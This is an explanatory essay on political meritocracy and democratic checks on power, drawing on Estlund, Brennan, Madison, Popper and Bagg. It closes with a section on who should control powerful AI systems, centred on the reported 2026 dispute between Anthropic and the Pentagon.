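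Estlund uses juries to defend democracy. A jailer should not free a convicted prisoner because he privately disagrees with the verdict, and a vigilante should not punish someone a jury has acquitted. Within limits, a verdict is morally binding even when it is wrong, because a proper trial tends to reach the right answer. Estlund thinks democratic laws can bind people for the same reason. He and Brennan agree that decisions backed by force should come from a reasonably reliable procedure. They disagree about whether elections are reliable enough, and comparing elections with juries cannot settle that.

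### Equal votes and equal standing

Other philosophers defend equal votes as part of treating people as equals. Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, starts from the fact that people disagree about justice, understand their own interests better than other people's, and tend to favour themselves. A ruling group may sincerely believe it gives everyone's interests equal weight, but the people it rules have good reason to doubt this, whereas they can see for themselves whether they have an equal vote. Estlund (2019) explains in *Epistocratic Paternalism* that Christiano values equal power as a public acknowledgement that the political system has equal regard for everyone's interests. His argument would be weaker if people agreed more and judged each other's interests more accurately.

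The American philosopher Niko Kolodny objects to social hierarchies, such as caste systems, in which some people rank above others. In Estlund's simplified version of the argument, people have a right not to live in one. Undemocratic government, including epistocracy, creates or is such a hierarchy, so people have a right against it. Elected officials also have more power than other citizens, but those citizens can remove them by an equal vote.

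*Democracy and Social Equality* argues that unequal political power is not in itself a form of social inequality, and that the two are at most connected in practice. A foreign surgeon who cannot vote where she lives may have higher social standing than most citizens who can. Kolodny's argument is more convincing when a whole class of natives permanently has less power than their neighbours. It is less convincing against a lottery for the vote, because losing a random draw does not mark anyone as inferior.

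In 1989 the American political theorist Charles Beitz objected to Mill's scheme because he expected a government elected by weighted votes to neglect the people with fewer votes, and he thought the scheme would damage their self-esteem. On Mill's scale, the state would tell an unskilled labourer that his vote was worth about a sixth of a lawyer's. People who fail a driving test are also officially judged incompetent, and most of them recover, but those who pass do not gain power over them. Psychologists would have to study how far unequal votes hurt people's self-respect, and the answer probably depends on whether the test seems fair.

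### Inequality that benefits everyone

Rawls argued that unequal incomes can be just if they make the worst-off people better off than any other arrangement would. Defenders of political meritocracy can say the same about unequal power. If competent rulers would make everyone safer and richer, people with fewer votes have a reason to accept the arrangement, and it need not insult them. Landa and Pevnick note that Beitz concedes that unequal votes would be consistent with political equality if they really benefited everyone. He doubts that they would, so for him, at least, the dispute about equality is largely about results.

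Rawls gave equal basic liberties, including political ones, priority over economic benefits, but interpreters disagree about whether this requires equal votes. *One Person, at Least One Vote?* discusses a reading in which plural voting is not fundamentally unjust, though likely resistance and the risk of abuse might be reasons never to introduce it.

A related argument accuses supporters of equal votes of levelling down, which means making some people worse off and no one better off for the sake of equality. Peña-Rangel (2022), in *Political equality, plural voting, and the leveling down objection*, points out that philosophers of all kinds reject equal wages if they would leave everyone poorer. Yet giving educated people more votes seems plainly objectionable. *Leveling down, all things considered* states that if levelling down is always wrong, people can defend "one person, one vote" only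 by its results or by some value other than equality.

Votes differ from wages because giving one person more voting power always gives someone else less. If 20 people out of 100 have two votes each and the rest have one, there are 120 votes. Each person with a single vote then has 1/120 of the power instead of 1/100, a loss of a sixth. Equalising votes returns that power to them, so it is not levelling down in power. It can still be levelling down in other respects, if equal votes lead to worse government that leaves these people poorer. They would have to weigh their income against their share of power and perhaps their self-respect. An end to famine would surely be worth the loss, though a small rise in income might not be.

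*Having Enough of a Say* (2025) discusses a different standard: everyone should have enough of a say, rather than an equal say. This standard could permit a modest version of Mill's scheme, in which everyone keeps a vote that matters, but rule out an exam that leaves some people with no vote. Supporters of the standard would have to explain how much is enough, which is difficult because any single vote in a national election has almost no effect.

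### An equal chance to qualify

Political meritocrats can also reply that fair competition for power is a form of political equality. Whether a country's competition is fair is a factual question, and unequal schools are strong evidence that it isn't.

Brennan's veto council, whose members would have to pass an exam, comes closer to this ideal than most schemes. In *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, Vandamme (2019) considers a version in which all citizens vote equally on which skills the exam should test. Anyone could take the exam, and nobody would need money for a campaign. Vandamme thinks such a council might escape Estlund's objection. He objects instead that its members would not answer to the public, which makes biased decisions more likely even if the members are good at choosing means to an end.

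An equal chance to gain power can also lead to very unequal power, as when a fair contest for a throne produces a king. *Principles of Political Equality and the Logic of Power* (Beramendi, Besley and Levi, 2026) includes anonymity, inclusiveness and representativeness among the requirements of political equality. In voting theory, anonymity means that the result stays the same if two people swap votes. Weighted voting fails this requirement even if people earned their weights fairly.

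*Plural voting and political equality* proposes letting the electorate freely choose who gets extra votes, rather than awarding them by a standard of competence. Each citizen might, for example, name someone they trust to receive one. Nobody could then complain that an examiner had declared them inferior, but popular people would gain power whether or not they had good judgement.

### Whether paternalists must accept epistocracy

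Many people who support equal votes also support laws that protect adults from their own mistakes, such as taxes on sugary drinks or compulsory retirement saving. In *Why Paternalists Must Endorse Epistocracy* (2022), Brennan and Christopher Freiman argue that this is inconsistent. If people's predictable mistakes justify restricting what they buy, similar mistakes should justify restricting how they vote. They conclude that paternalists must accept either more interference with voting or less interference with what people buy. In *Political Paternalism*, Caplan similarly asks how it could be wrong to stop a group from hurting itself if it is right to stop an individual.

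Estlund's 2019 paper supports part of this argument. The usual complaint against paternalism is that people should be free to run their own lives, but voters also help to run other people's lives, so they have a weaker claim to make their own mistakes. However, Estlund also finds an important difference between paternalistic laws and epistocracy. When a democracy taxes sugary drinks, the tax applies to everyone, and everyone had an equal say in choosing the government that imposed it. An epistocracy gives some citizens power over others that the others do not have over them, so a person can consistently accept the tax and object to epistocracy.

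The evidence for cigarette taxes is also stronger than the evidence for voter exams. Researchers have shown that smoking kills people and that taxing cigarettes reduces smoking, but nobody has shown that a voter exam would improve government. A paternalist who demands good evidence before restricting people's choices can therefore support cigarette taxes and reject voter exams, at least for now.

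Almost everyone accepts one competence threshold for voting, because they deny young children the vote. Estlund asks why the threshold should not be higher. One answer is that an age limit excludes everybody for the same number of years, so no group is permanently ruled without a vote. A government could also manipulate exam questions more easily than people's ages. These answers explain why age is a better criterion than an exam, but not why competence should stop mattering at eighteen.

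Estlund concedes that a large enough gap in competence might override the right to an equal say. He thinks defenders of democracy must therefore show that equality justifies accepting decisions that may be worse, or that democracy performs well enough to keep any loss in quality small. Adults differ widely in what they know about politics, but nobody has shown that the gaps in their political judgement are nearly as large as the gap between an adult's judgement and a young child's.

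## Limiting power when no one can be trusted with it

Even if better judgement gave some people a right to rule, it would not stop them from abusing power. The British writer C. S. Lewis thought this was the real case for democracy. In *Equality*, a 1943 magazine article, he wrote that "no man can be trusted with unchecked power over his fellows". He rejected the belief, which he attributed to many democrats, that people are so wise and good that everyone deserves a share in government. He thought it was false, and dangerous because enemies of democracy profit whenever somebody exposes it. He said that he did not deserve a share in governing a hen-roost, and that most people did not either. Lewis did not contradict Aristotle's claim that some people are fit only to be slaves, but he opposed slavery because he saw no one fit to be a master.

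### From "most people" to "no one"

Lewis agrees with Plato that most people are unworthy of power, yet he wants to limit power rather than reserve it for a few. That conclusion does not follow from the unworthiness of most people. If nine people in ten are unworthy and everyone can see who the rest are, the obvious course is to put the rest in charge. The case for limiting everyone's power requires either that no one is worthy of unchecked power or that nobody can reliably identify the people who are. Lewis held the first view because he believed in the Fall of Man, but the second is easier to defend.

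How reliable the identification must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that removing the limits on an official does an amount of good *B* if the official is worthy and an amount of harm *H* if not. Removing them is a good bet only if the chance that the official is worthy is greater than

*H*/(*B* + *H*).

If an unworthy official would do 20 times as much harm as a worthy one would do good, the chance that an official is worthy must exceed 20/21, or about 95%, for unchecked power to do more good than harm on average. In the earlier examples, two independent screens gave a chance of 64%, and four promotions in a row reached 97% only if every board made its mistakes independently. So someone can believe there are many worthy people and still refuse to give any of them unchecked power.

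If most members of a voting body are selfish, the body can act as though all of them were. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that constitutions should be designed as if every man were a knave. He admitted that this is "false in fact", since many people are honest. But he thought people behave worse in groups, because members of a party can count on its approval for whatever serves its interest. A senate also follows its majority, so if 51 of its 101 members vote together for private gain, the result is the same as if all 101 did. Hume went too far in saying that self-interest will always sway the majority, since selfish members often want different things.

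### Madison's and Popper's answers

James Madison accepted a similar view of human nature and asked how a government could work in spite of it. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), he argued that a government must first be able to control the people and then be made to control itself. He considered elections the main control on government, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions".

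Madison's chief precaution was to divide power among branches that can resist each other. He wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing or paying the members of another. Each branch also needs legal means to defend itself, and its members need a personal motive to use them. Madison found this motive in ambition, which people who seek office usually have plenty of. A senator who enjoys being important will resist a president who tries to take over the Senate's powers, even if the senator cares nothing for the Constitution.

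Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two houses chosen in different ways. Dividing power between the states and the national government added another protection. He made an exception for judges by letting other officials appoint them, because judges need special qualifications and soon stop depending on whoever gave them a permanent post.

Formal powers are a poor guide to whether such a system will work. Hume observed that the British House of Commons could have taken over the whole government by refusing to grant the king money. He thought it didn't because the king had many well-paid offices to give to its members, so most of them would have lost by seizing power even though the House as a body would have gained. Hume knew that people called this corruption, and he defended some of it as necessary to keep the balance.

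Madison also feared that a majority might oppress a minority. One remedy is a ruler who does not depend on the people, such as a hereditary king. Madison considered this precarious because such a ruler may side with the majority or turn against both groups, an objection that also applies to Plato's guardians. Madison preferred a large country with so many interests and religious sects that an unjust majority would rarely form. This works less well where one division, such as race, outweighs all the others, as the history of slavery and segregation in the United States shows.

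In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that political philosophers ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought they had been wrong, since Plato, to ask "Who should rule?" That question invites answers nobody can object to, such as "the wisest", and leaves out what happens when the choice goes wrong.

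Popper's argument requires only that governments are not always good or wise. He suspected that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, but said his case did not depend on this. That was prudent, since the Swedish evidence suggests that elected politicians can be well above average in ability.

Popper divided governments into those that people can remove without bloodshed, which he called democracies, and those they can remove only by a successful revolution, which he called tyrannies. On this definition, a majority has no special claim to be right. Its vote is a way of dismissing a government, and Popper felt free to keep opposing its decisions.

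This led Popper to criticise proportional representation for making governments harder to dismiss. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for the German magazine Der Spiegel, he argued that a party that falls from 52% of the vote to 45% may stay in office by forming a coalition with a small party, even though most voters now oppose it. He preferred a system with two large parties, in which one clearly loses each election. But coalition partners can also restrain each other between elections, which is useful if neither can be trusted with power.

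Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* raises a harder problem for Popper's definition, which is that voters may peacefully replace a government that believes in democracy with one that does not. Popper conceded that no method of avoiding tyranny is foolproof. His theory explains why people should resist the new government if it abolishes elections, even though a majority chose it, but not how they could succeed, which depends on the courts, the army and the strength of the opposition.

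### Whether power makes people worse

A good screen might find people who are worthy when they take office, but they may not stay that way. It is hard to tell from studying real officials whether power corrupts, because corrupt people may also be keener to seek power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) by appointing the leaders. According to Government Executive (2014), they randomly assigned participants from a Swiss university to lead or follow.

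In an experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, each leader divided real money between themselves and their followers, who had no say. For every extra 5 units a leader took, the followers together lost 6, leaving the whole group 1 unit poorer. The researchers varied power by giving some leaders more followers, or more ways of dividing the money.

In the first experiment, with 478 participants, having more followers and having more options each made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. In the second, with 240 participants, leaders made repeated decisions after learning what the participants thought a responsible leader should do. Leaders who scored high on a personality measure of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

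Bendahan and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. A leader who takes an amount *x*, which is more than the amount *n* that social norms allow, gets a satisfaction of

*L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × (*x* − *n*).

Here *L* is the money the leader starts with, *l* is the gain from each unit taken, and *c*(*p*) is the discomfort of each unit taken beyond the norm. This discomfort falls as the leader's power *p* rises. A leader breaks the norm if *l* is greater than *c*(*p*). If the gain is 5 and the discomfort is 6 for a weak leader but 4 for a powerful one, only the powerful leader breaks it.

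A simpler explanation for part of the result is that leaders with more options may take more because they have more opportunities, even if their consciences haven't changed. This hardly matters to someone designing an institution, since removing the opportunities would help either way.

These experiments are good evidence that power can worsen conduct, because the leaders did not choose their role. But the stakes were small, and the leaders faced no voters, courts or journalists, so the results apply best to unchecked power. The finding about testosterone is more tentative, since interactions between hormones and circumstances are hard to establish with a few hundred people. Mead (2018), who studies whether power makes people feel entitled, notes that not everyone misuses it. The evidence therefore does not establish Lewis's claim that no one can be trusted, but it does suggest that screening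 people for honesty when they enter office is not enough.

### Rent-seeking and the threat of revolt

Economists use the term "rent-seeking" for trying to gain wealth without creating any, as when a minister uses a licensing law to enrich relatives. Landa and Pevnick ask what would stop educated citizens from using their extra votes to pass laws that favour themselves, or the heads of a meritocratic hierarchy from running it for their own benefit. A free press, one of Bell's remedies, would help only while the leaders tolerated it.

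Fear of an uprising limits even rulers who never face an election. Suppose a revolt would cost each citizen $1,000 in danger and lost income, and the next government would take nothing. The rulers can then take almost $1,000 from each citizen before a revolt becomes worthwhile. If citizens could instead remove them by spending an hour at a polling station, the rulers would have to take much less.

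In practice, rulers can often take more than this, because nobody wants to revolt alone and citizens may not know how many others would join. Landa and Pevnick note that the public's power to threaten its rulers also depends on technology. Popper points out that even the most powerful tyrant depends on police and henchmen and has to make concessions to them. This limits the tyrant's power, but it may do little for everyone else, since the cheapest way to keep the henchmen loyal may be to share the spoils.

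### Capture of the voting test

Rulers who decide who may vote can protect themselves without force. Suppose 100 citizens vote, of whom 20 left school early, 50 finished school and 30 have degrees. Party A has the support of 60% of the first group, 42% of the second and 60% of the third, so it wins by 51 votes to 49. If it then restricts the vote to graduates, it will win the next election by 18 votes to 12. If Party B set the rule instead and excluded only those who left school early, B would win by 41 votes to 39. Either party could say it was raising the standard of the electorate.

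The political scientist Samuel Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude* (2018), considers manipulating a test for voters more dangerous than gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Gerrymandering has limits because the same people still vote. A government that changes who votes can win more easily next time and then adjust the test again. Brennan himself guesses that American Democrats would want a very low or very high requirement, while Republicans would prefer a middling one, such as a high-school diploma.

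In *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, Gibbons replies that critics make capture sound too easy. Opponents could challenge a biased test in court, as Americans have successfully challenged some districts drawn along racial lines. Opponents could also predict the questions the government was likely to ask and teach their supporters the answers, or even pay them to learn.

Gibbons admits that both defences have weaknesses. Courts may refuse to intervene, as the US Supreme Court did in 2019 when it ruled that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. Teaching millions of people new facts is also harder than choosing questions that one's own supporters can already answer. Bagg adds that paying for this teaching would make parties more dependent on rich donors.

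Capture would also defeat one of the better arguments for a voter exam, which is that better-informed voters might notice and punish politicians who favour an industry over the public. Gibbons points out that a government designing the test to favour its own supporters has no reason to select the voters who would watch it most closely.

Gibbons's main reply is that democratic governments already have powers open to the same abuse. A government that restricts misinformation can silence its critics and spare its allies. One that controls immigration can admit people likely to vote for it, and one that sets taxes can drive its opponents' supporters out of the area. He argues that if the risk of capture rules out epistocracy, it may rule out some of these powers too.

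He is right that a risk of abuse is not a sufficient reason to reject an institution. But voters can punish a government for unfair taxes or a foolish immigration policy, provided that they still have the vote. A captured voting test disables this means of correcting other abuses. Restrictions on speech come closest to doing the same, because voters cannot punish abuses that nobody is allowed to tell them about. States can also do without voter exams, but not without taxes.

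### Goldstein's commitment problem

A council that can veto laws may seem safer than a voter exam, because everyone keeps an equal vote. Goldstein, in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, argues that it could nevertheless undo part of what universal suffrage achieved. He builds on a theory of democratisation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which runs as follows:

1. A rich elite governs, and the poor are occasionally organised enough to threaten a revolution.
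2. The elite promises to share its wealth, but the poor know that it can break the promise once the danger has passed.
3. The elite therefore gives everyone the vote. This puts taxes and spending in the hands of the majority, and the elite cannot easily take the vote back.

Goldstein adds, as a fourth step, that a veto council selected for competence would probably have different preferences from the median voter, whose views fall in the middle of the electorate. If the council could strike down laws that redistribute wealth, the promise would again depend partly on people who might not want to keep it.

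A simplified example shows how this could matter. Suppose that redistribution is worth $1,000 a year to a poor family, and that a revolution would be worth $600 a year after allowing for the destruction. If the poor can threaten revolution only one year in four, and the elite pays only in those years, its promise is worth an average of $250 a year, and the poor do better to revolt. Universal suffrage is worth the full $1,000, so they accept it. If a veto council then blocks a share *v* of the redistribution, they will still prefer democracy to revolution only if

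(1 − *v*) × $1,000 > $600.

A council that blocked 30% would leave them $700 a year and keep the peace, but if it blocked half, they would get only $500 and revolution would again be the better choice.

The argument is weaker for rich and stable democracies, where poor people have a lot to lose from a revolution and hardly anyone is planning one. Many democracies have also survived with courts or upper houses that can block popular laws. Goldstein doesn't settle how large the problem would be or how it compares with the difficulty democracies themselves have in keeping promises. His argument does show that even a council of honest experts could be destabilising if its members don't want what the majority wants.

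In The National Interest's *Against Democracy*, Brennan writes that any reasonable epistocracy would spread power widely and keep the usual checks and balances. This answers Lewis's objection to unchecked power, but it does not fully answer Goldstein, because the council is itself a check and Goldstein is concerned about whom it would protect.

### Why losers accept elections

Elections can remove rulers peacefully only if rulers leave when they lose. The political scientist Adam Przeworski proposed that elections encourage this by revealing how much support each side has, which lets the losers see that they might lose a fight too.

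A party that loses an election also has reason to accept the result if it has a good enough chance of winning later. Suppose that holding office is worth 100 to a party that has just lost, and that it has a 40% chance of winning next time. Waiting is then worth 40. If fighting would succeed half the time but do the party 30 worth of harm, it is worth only 50 − 30 = 20, so the party waits. If the winners rig the system so that the losers' chance falls to 10%, waiting is worth only 10 and fighting becomes the better option. A governing party that expects to lose some day therefore has reason to treat its opponents fairly.

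James Fearon, another political scientist, explained why leaders do not cancel elections. Only a leader who expects to lose has much reason to cancel one. Unhappy citizens can therefore infer from a cancellation that many others are unhappy too, which is what they most need to know before they protest.

Neither mechanism always works. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because of the Second World War, and few people took the delay as a sign that the government was unpopular. And an election reveals support only to people who believe the count. After Donald Trump lost the 2020 US presidential election, many of his supporters thought he had won, and some stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result.

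A meritocracy without national elections lacks both mechanisms. It could manage without them only if almost everyone agreed on who had the most merit, but ambitious politicians would have strong reasons to disagree.

### Elections as a barrier to entrenched power

Bagg thinks defenders of democracy are wrong to argue that voters are collectively wise. He accepts much of the evidence that they are not, and defends democracy because it limits the power of elites. His central concept is state capture, in which one faction uses state power for its own ends at the expense of everyone else.

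Merit in politics is so vague that it is especially useful to leaders who want to capture a meritocracy. They can promote allies at every level and describe each choice as a judgement of ability. Science also relies on judgements of merit, but scientists mostly agree on standards within their fields, and fewer people gain power from bending them.

Elected leaders also try to entrench themselves. According to Bagg, three things hold them back: they may lose the next election and face retaliation, organised opponents can resist them, and some officials, lawyers and journalists sincerely believe in the rules. A meritocracy without elections would have to rely mainly on sincere belief, which Bagg expects to fail eventually. The abolition of China's presidential term limits fits this prediction.

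The vote also gives rulers a reason to pay attention to people they might otherwise ignore. Mill argued that even honest rulers are too busy to think much about anyone they can safely disregard. Malcolm's *Epistocracy and Public Interests* supports this with the economist Amartya Sen's observation that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. The paper also cites a study of the floods in Germany a month before its 2002 election. The government responded with a huge relief effort, and its main party gained about seven percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of that gain lasted until the next election.

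But famines and floods are unusually visible. American research has found that voters reward politicians for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, which often saves more money. The threat of removal therefore protects people best against harms they can see and blame on somebody.

Malcolm thinks only two of six alternatives to universal suffrage, the enfranchisement lottery and the simulated oracle, would keep this benefit. Politicians could not safely neglect any large group under either scheme, because under the lottery they do not know in advance who will vote, and the simulated oracle counts everyone. Mill's plural voting does worse by his own argument, because it gives politicians less reason to care about labourers than about lawyers.

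### Why experts should answer to amateurs

If every powerful person should answer to somebody, so should the people who review them. Harrison (2024), in *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs*, describes how the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak deal with this regress. A state cannot keep adding experts to review the experts below them, so the chain of review has to end somewhere.

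The chain of accountability could end with one person who answers to nobody. Imperial Germany had a capable bureaucracy in which officials answered to their superiors, but Kaiser Wilhelm II, at the top, was badly unprepared to lead the country through the First World War. The chain could instead end in a circle of leaders who review each other, as Julius Caesar, Pompey and Crassus were supposed to do in Rome, but such leaders can agree to overlook each other's failures. Bendor and Swistak conclude that the chain should end with non-experts, who in a democracy are the voters.

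This arrangement is less strange than it sounds, because almost everyone is an amateur outside their own field. A president who appoints a central banker is usually an amateur in economics. Bendor thinks non-experts can still judge experts by their record. If climate models keep making wrong predictions, for example, people should stop listening to the scientists who built them. Judging by record works well where results are frequent and easy to measure, as in baseball, but less well for policies whose effects take 40 years to appear.

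Voters answer to nobody, so the chain of accountability ends with another unaccountable group. This group is safer because it is too large to conspire easily and none of its members has much power alone. A majority can still mistreat a minority, which is why Madison wanted protections besides elections.

### What checks cost

Checks on power need competent and honest people to run them. Popper compared institutions to fortresses, which must be "well designed and manned". A court full of the president's friends will not restrain the president. Limiting power therefore makes the problem of finding worthy people easier but does not remove it. An auditor who can only expose theft needs less virtue than a minister who controls the money, and a reporter can reveal that a bridge is unsafe without being able to build one.

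Checks also block good decisions. Suppose one body must approve each law, and it passes 90% of good proposals and 50% of bad ones. If three such bodies must all approve each law and they judge independently, 73% of good proposals pass and only 12.5% of bad ones. The table shows the net benefit from ten proposals, counting each good law as +1 and each bad law as −1.

| Share of proposals that are bad | One body must approve | Three bodies must approve |
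|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Extra checks help when many proposals are bad and do harm when most are good. Someone who thinks officials are generally unworthy of power therefore has a consistent reason to want more checks. But if one party controls all three bodies and they always agree, the second and third add no protection. Bagg cites legal scholars who argue for this reason that dividing power between parties matters more than dividing it between branches.

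Madison feared that a president with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Between 1897 and 1937, the US Supreme Court repeatedly struck down economic laws that large majorities supported. Some of the judges believed they were protecting the general interest, but Bagg thinks they were protecting a small group of industrialists.

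Bagg argues that a state too weak to tax or regulate the rich leaves them free to grow more powerful, until they can take over the state itself. Local self-government can have a similar effect, as when Southern states in America used it to defend segregation until the federal government intervened. Limits on official power can therefore move power to people nobody elected and nobody can remove. Bagg wants states to restrain officials and also act against concentrated private power, though he accepts that some of this action will backfire.

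The weakest point of Popper's approach is that voters dismiss a government only after it has done damage. This is acceptable when the next government can repair the damage, as it can with a bad tax, but not when a single act does irreversible damage. For example, the president of the United States can order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress or the courts.

For such acts, a check has to stop them beforehand. If one person controls a weapon and has a 1% chance each year of using it disastrously, the chance of disaster over 50 years is about 40%. If two people must agree, and each independently has a 1% chance of wanting to use it in a given year, the chance over 50 years falls to about 0.5%. But two officials who see the same false alarm are not independent. Requiring more people to agree also takes time, and a country under attack may have only minutes to respond.

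The remaining option is to abolish the power so that no successor can inherit it. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, shortly before the end of white minority rule. Some historians suspect the outgoing government did so partly because it did not trust whoever would govern next.

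## Who should control powerful AI systems

Few governments or companies want to give up powerful AI, so somebody will control it. That control is positional power, because it comes with a job. The head of an AI company has the final say over how its systems behave, and the next head will have it too. The candidates for this power include elected officials, the experts who develop AI, randomly chosen citizens and the general public. Some people would let AI systems make the decisions, an option the next section considers.

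### Building, permitting and using

Control of an AI system can mean three kinds of access:

- deciding how to build it, including what it refuses to do and whose orders it follows
- deciding what people may use it for, through laws, contracts and terms of service
- using it

Far more people use AI systems than decide how to build them. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the chatbot ChatGPT helped its American maker, OpenAI, pass a billion monthly users in June 2026. But a small team at OpenAI's rival Anthropic wrote the "constitution" for its model Claude, with input from a few outside experts and Claude itself. Nobody needs unusual virtue to ask a chatbot for a recipe, whereas deciding what a chatbot with a billion users will refuse to discuss is a great power. Most people could therefore be worthy of using AI but unworthy of deciding how to build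 it.

| Arrangement | Who decides how to build it | Who decides what people may use it for | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial model | The company | The company, within the law | The public |
| Military model sold for "all lawful uses" | The company | Lawmakers, courts and the military | The military |
| Government project | Officials | Officials, within the law | Whoever the government admits |
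| Open-weight model | The company, then anyone who alters a copy | Lawmakers and courts | Anyone with suitable computers |

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Other people can then run and alter their own copies.

The builder has some power over the other two kinds of access. A company that trains a model to refuse certain requests has restricted its use, even if no contract does. This made it hard for the US government and Anthropic to agree on where one side's control should end.

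### What the Pentagon and Anthropic demanded

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, Chalfant reported in *Debatable* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Amodei refused on the 26th.

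The government did more than end the contract. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. It also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that governments had historically kept such labels for Chinese or Russian-owned companies such as Huawei.

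The Pentagon worried that a supplier might interfere during an operation. One of its officials, Emil Michael, cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" and an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

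OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its contract allowed "all lawful purposes" but cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. OpenAI also kept the right to add technical limits, such as a program that checks each request and blocks any that cross the company's red lines. Anthropic had relied mainly on limiting what the Pentagon could use its model for, while OpenAI relied more on its control over how the system was built.

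It is unclear how much protection this gives. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the published part of the contract tied the Pentagon to current interpretations of surveillance law, but the Pentagon can rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons at any time. Leo Gao, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, called the extra terms "window dressing". OpenAI also admitted that it could not stop agencies from buying commercial data, such as phone location records.

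### Unelected executives and elected officials

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the dispute was about control. He wrote in a memo to staff, quoted in a CNN story on the TV station KQ2's website, that a private company cannot be more powerful than the elected government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he again put a democratically elected government above "unelected private companies" when he answered questions online a few days later. Nobody elected Hegseth either, but he answers to an elected president, and Congress can change the laws that bind him. Customers and shareholders can pressure Altman or Amodei, but most of the people their systems affect cannot dismiss them.

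Elected officials can abuse power too, and AI could help them do it. Angus King, a senator who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, told Chalfant that AI combined with the government's tax, health and other records could "turn us into a police state". Altman shares some of this fear, saying that a government that approved of mass domestic surveillance would terrify him. He pledged that OpenAI would not take part even if it became legal, because the Constitution forbids it. But this pledge lets an unelected company overrule the government's view of the law, which is hard to reconcile with his general position.

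An election also gives a government authority only over its own citizens. OpenAI operates in all but seven countries, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* (2026). An American model can change the life of a Canadian who has no vote on Hegseth or Altman.

Anthropic's expertise supports some of its claims better than others. A developer probably knows more than a general about whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets without supervision, so Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons deserves weight. But the company has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a free country should tolerate. In either case, being right would not entitle it to make the final decision, and Estlund calls the assumption that it would the expert/boss fallacy.

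However, a company does not govern anyone by refusing to sell something. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that Anthropic and the Pentagon were both free to walk away, and that only the government's threats were inappropriate. Leading models performed about equally well, and the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models. Anthropic's refusal was therefore an inconvenience to the military. If one company were years ahead of its competitors, the same refusal would amount to a veto over national defence.

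Sanders and Schneier trust neither side and want legislators to restrict military uses of AI that the public finds unacceptable. Chatham House also complains that people are settling the most important questions about AI in contract negotiations. A law has advantages over a contract because it binds every supplier, and the next Secretary of War as well as this one. But the majority that passes a law can also repeal it, and King thought the subject's complexity had kept Congress from acting.

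### What the courts have decided

The government used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts have reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March 2026. On 27 August she set aside the label based on the narrower law, writing that the government's record of reasons was "slim". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. If she is right, this is the kind of abuse that Altman's critics feared.

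On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other label by two votes to one. The label rests on a 2018 law about the risk that somebody might "manipulate" a product so that it fails. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but thought the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off, but the judges answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

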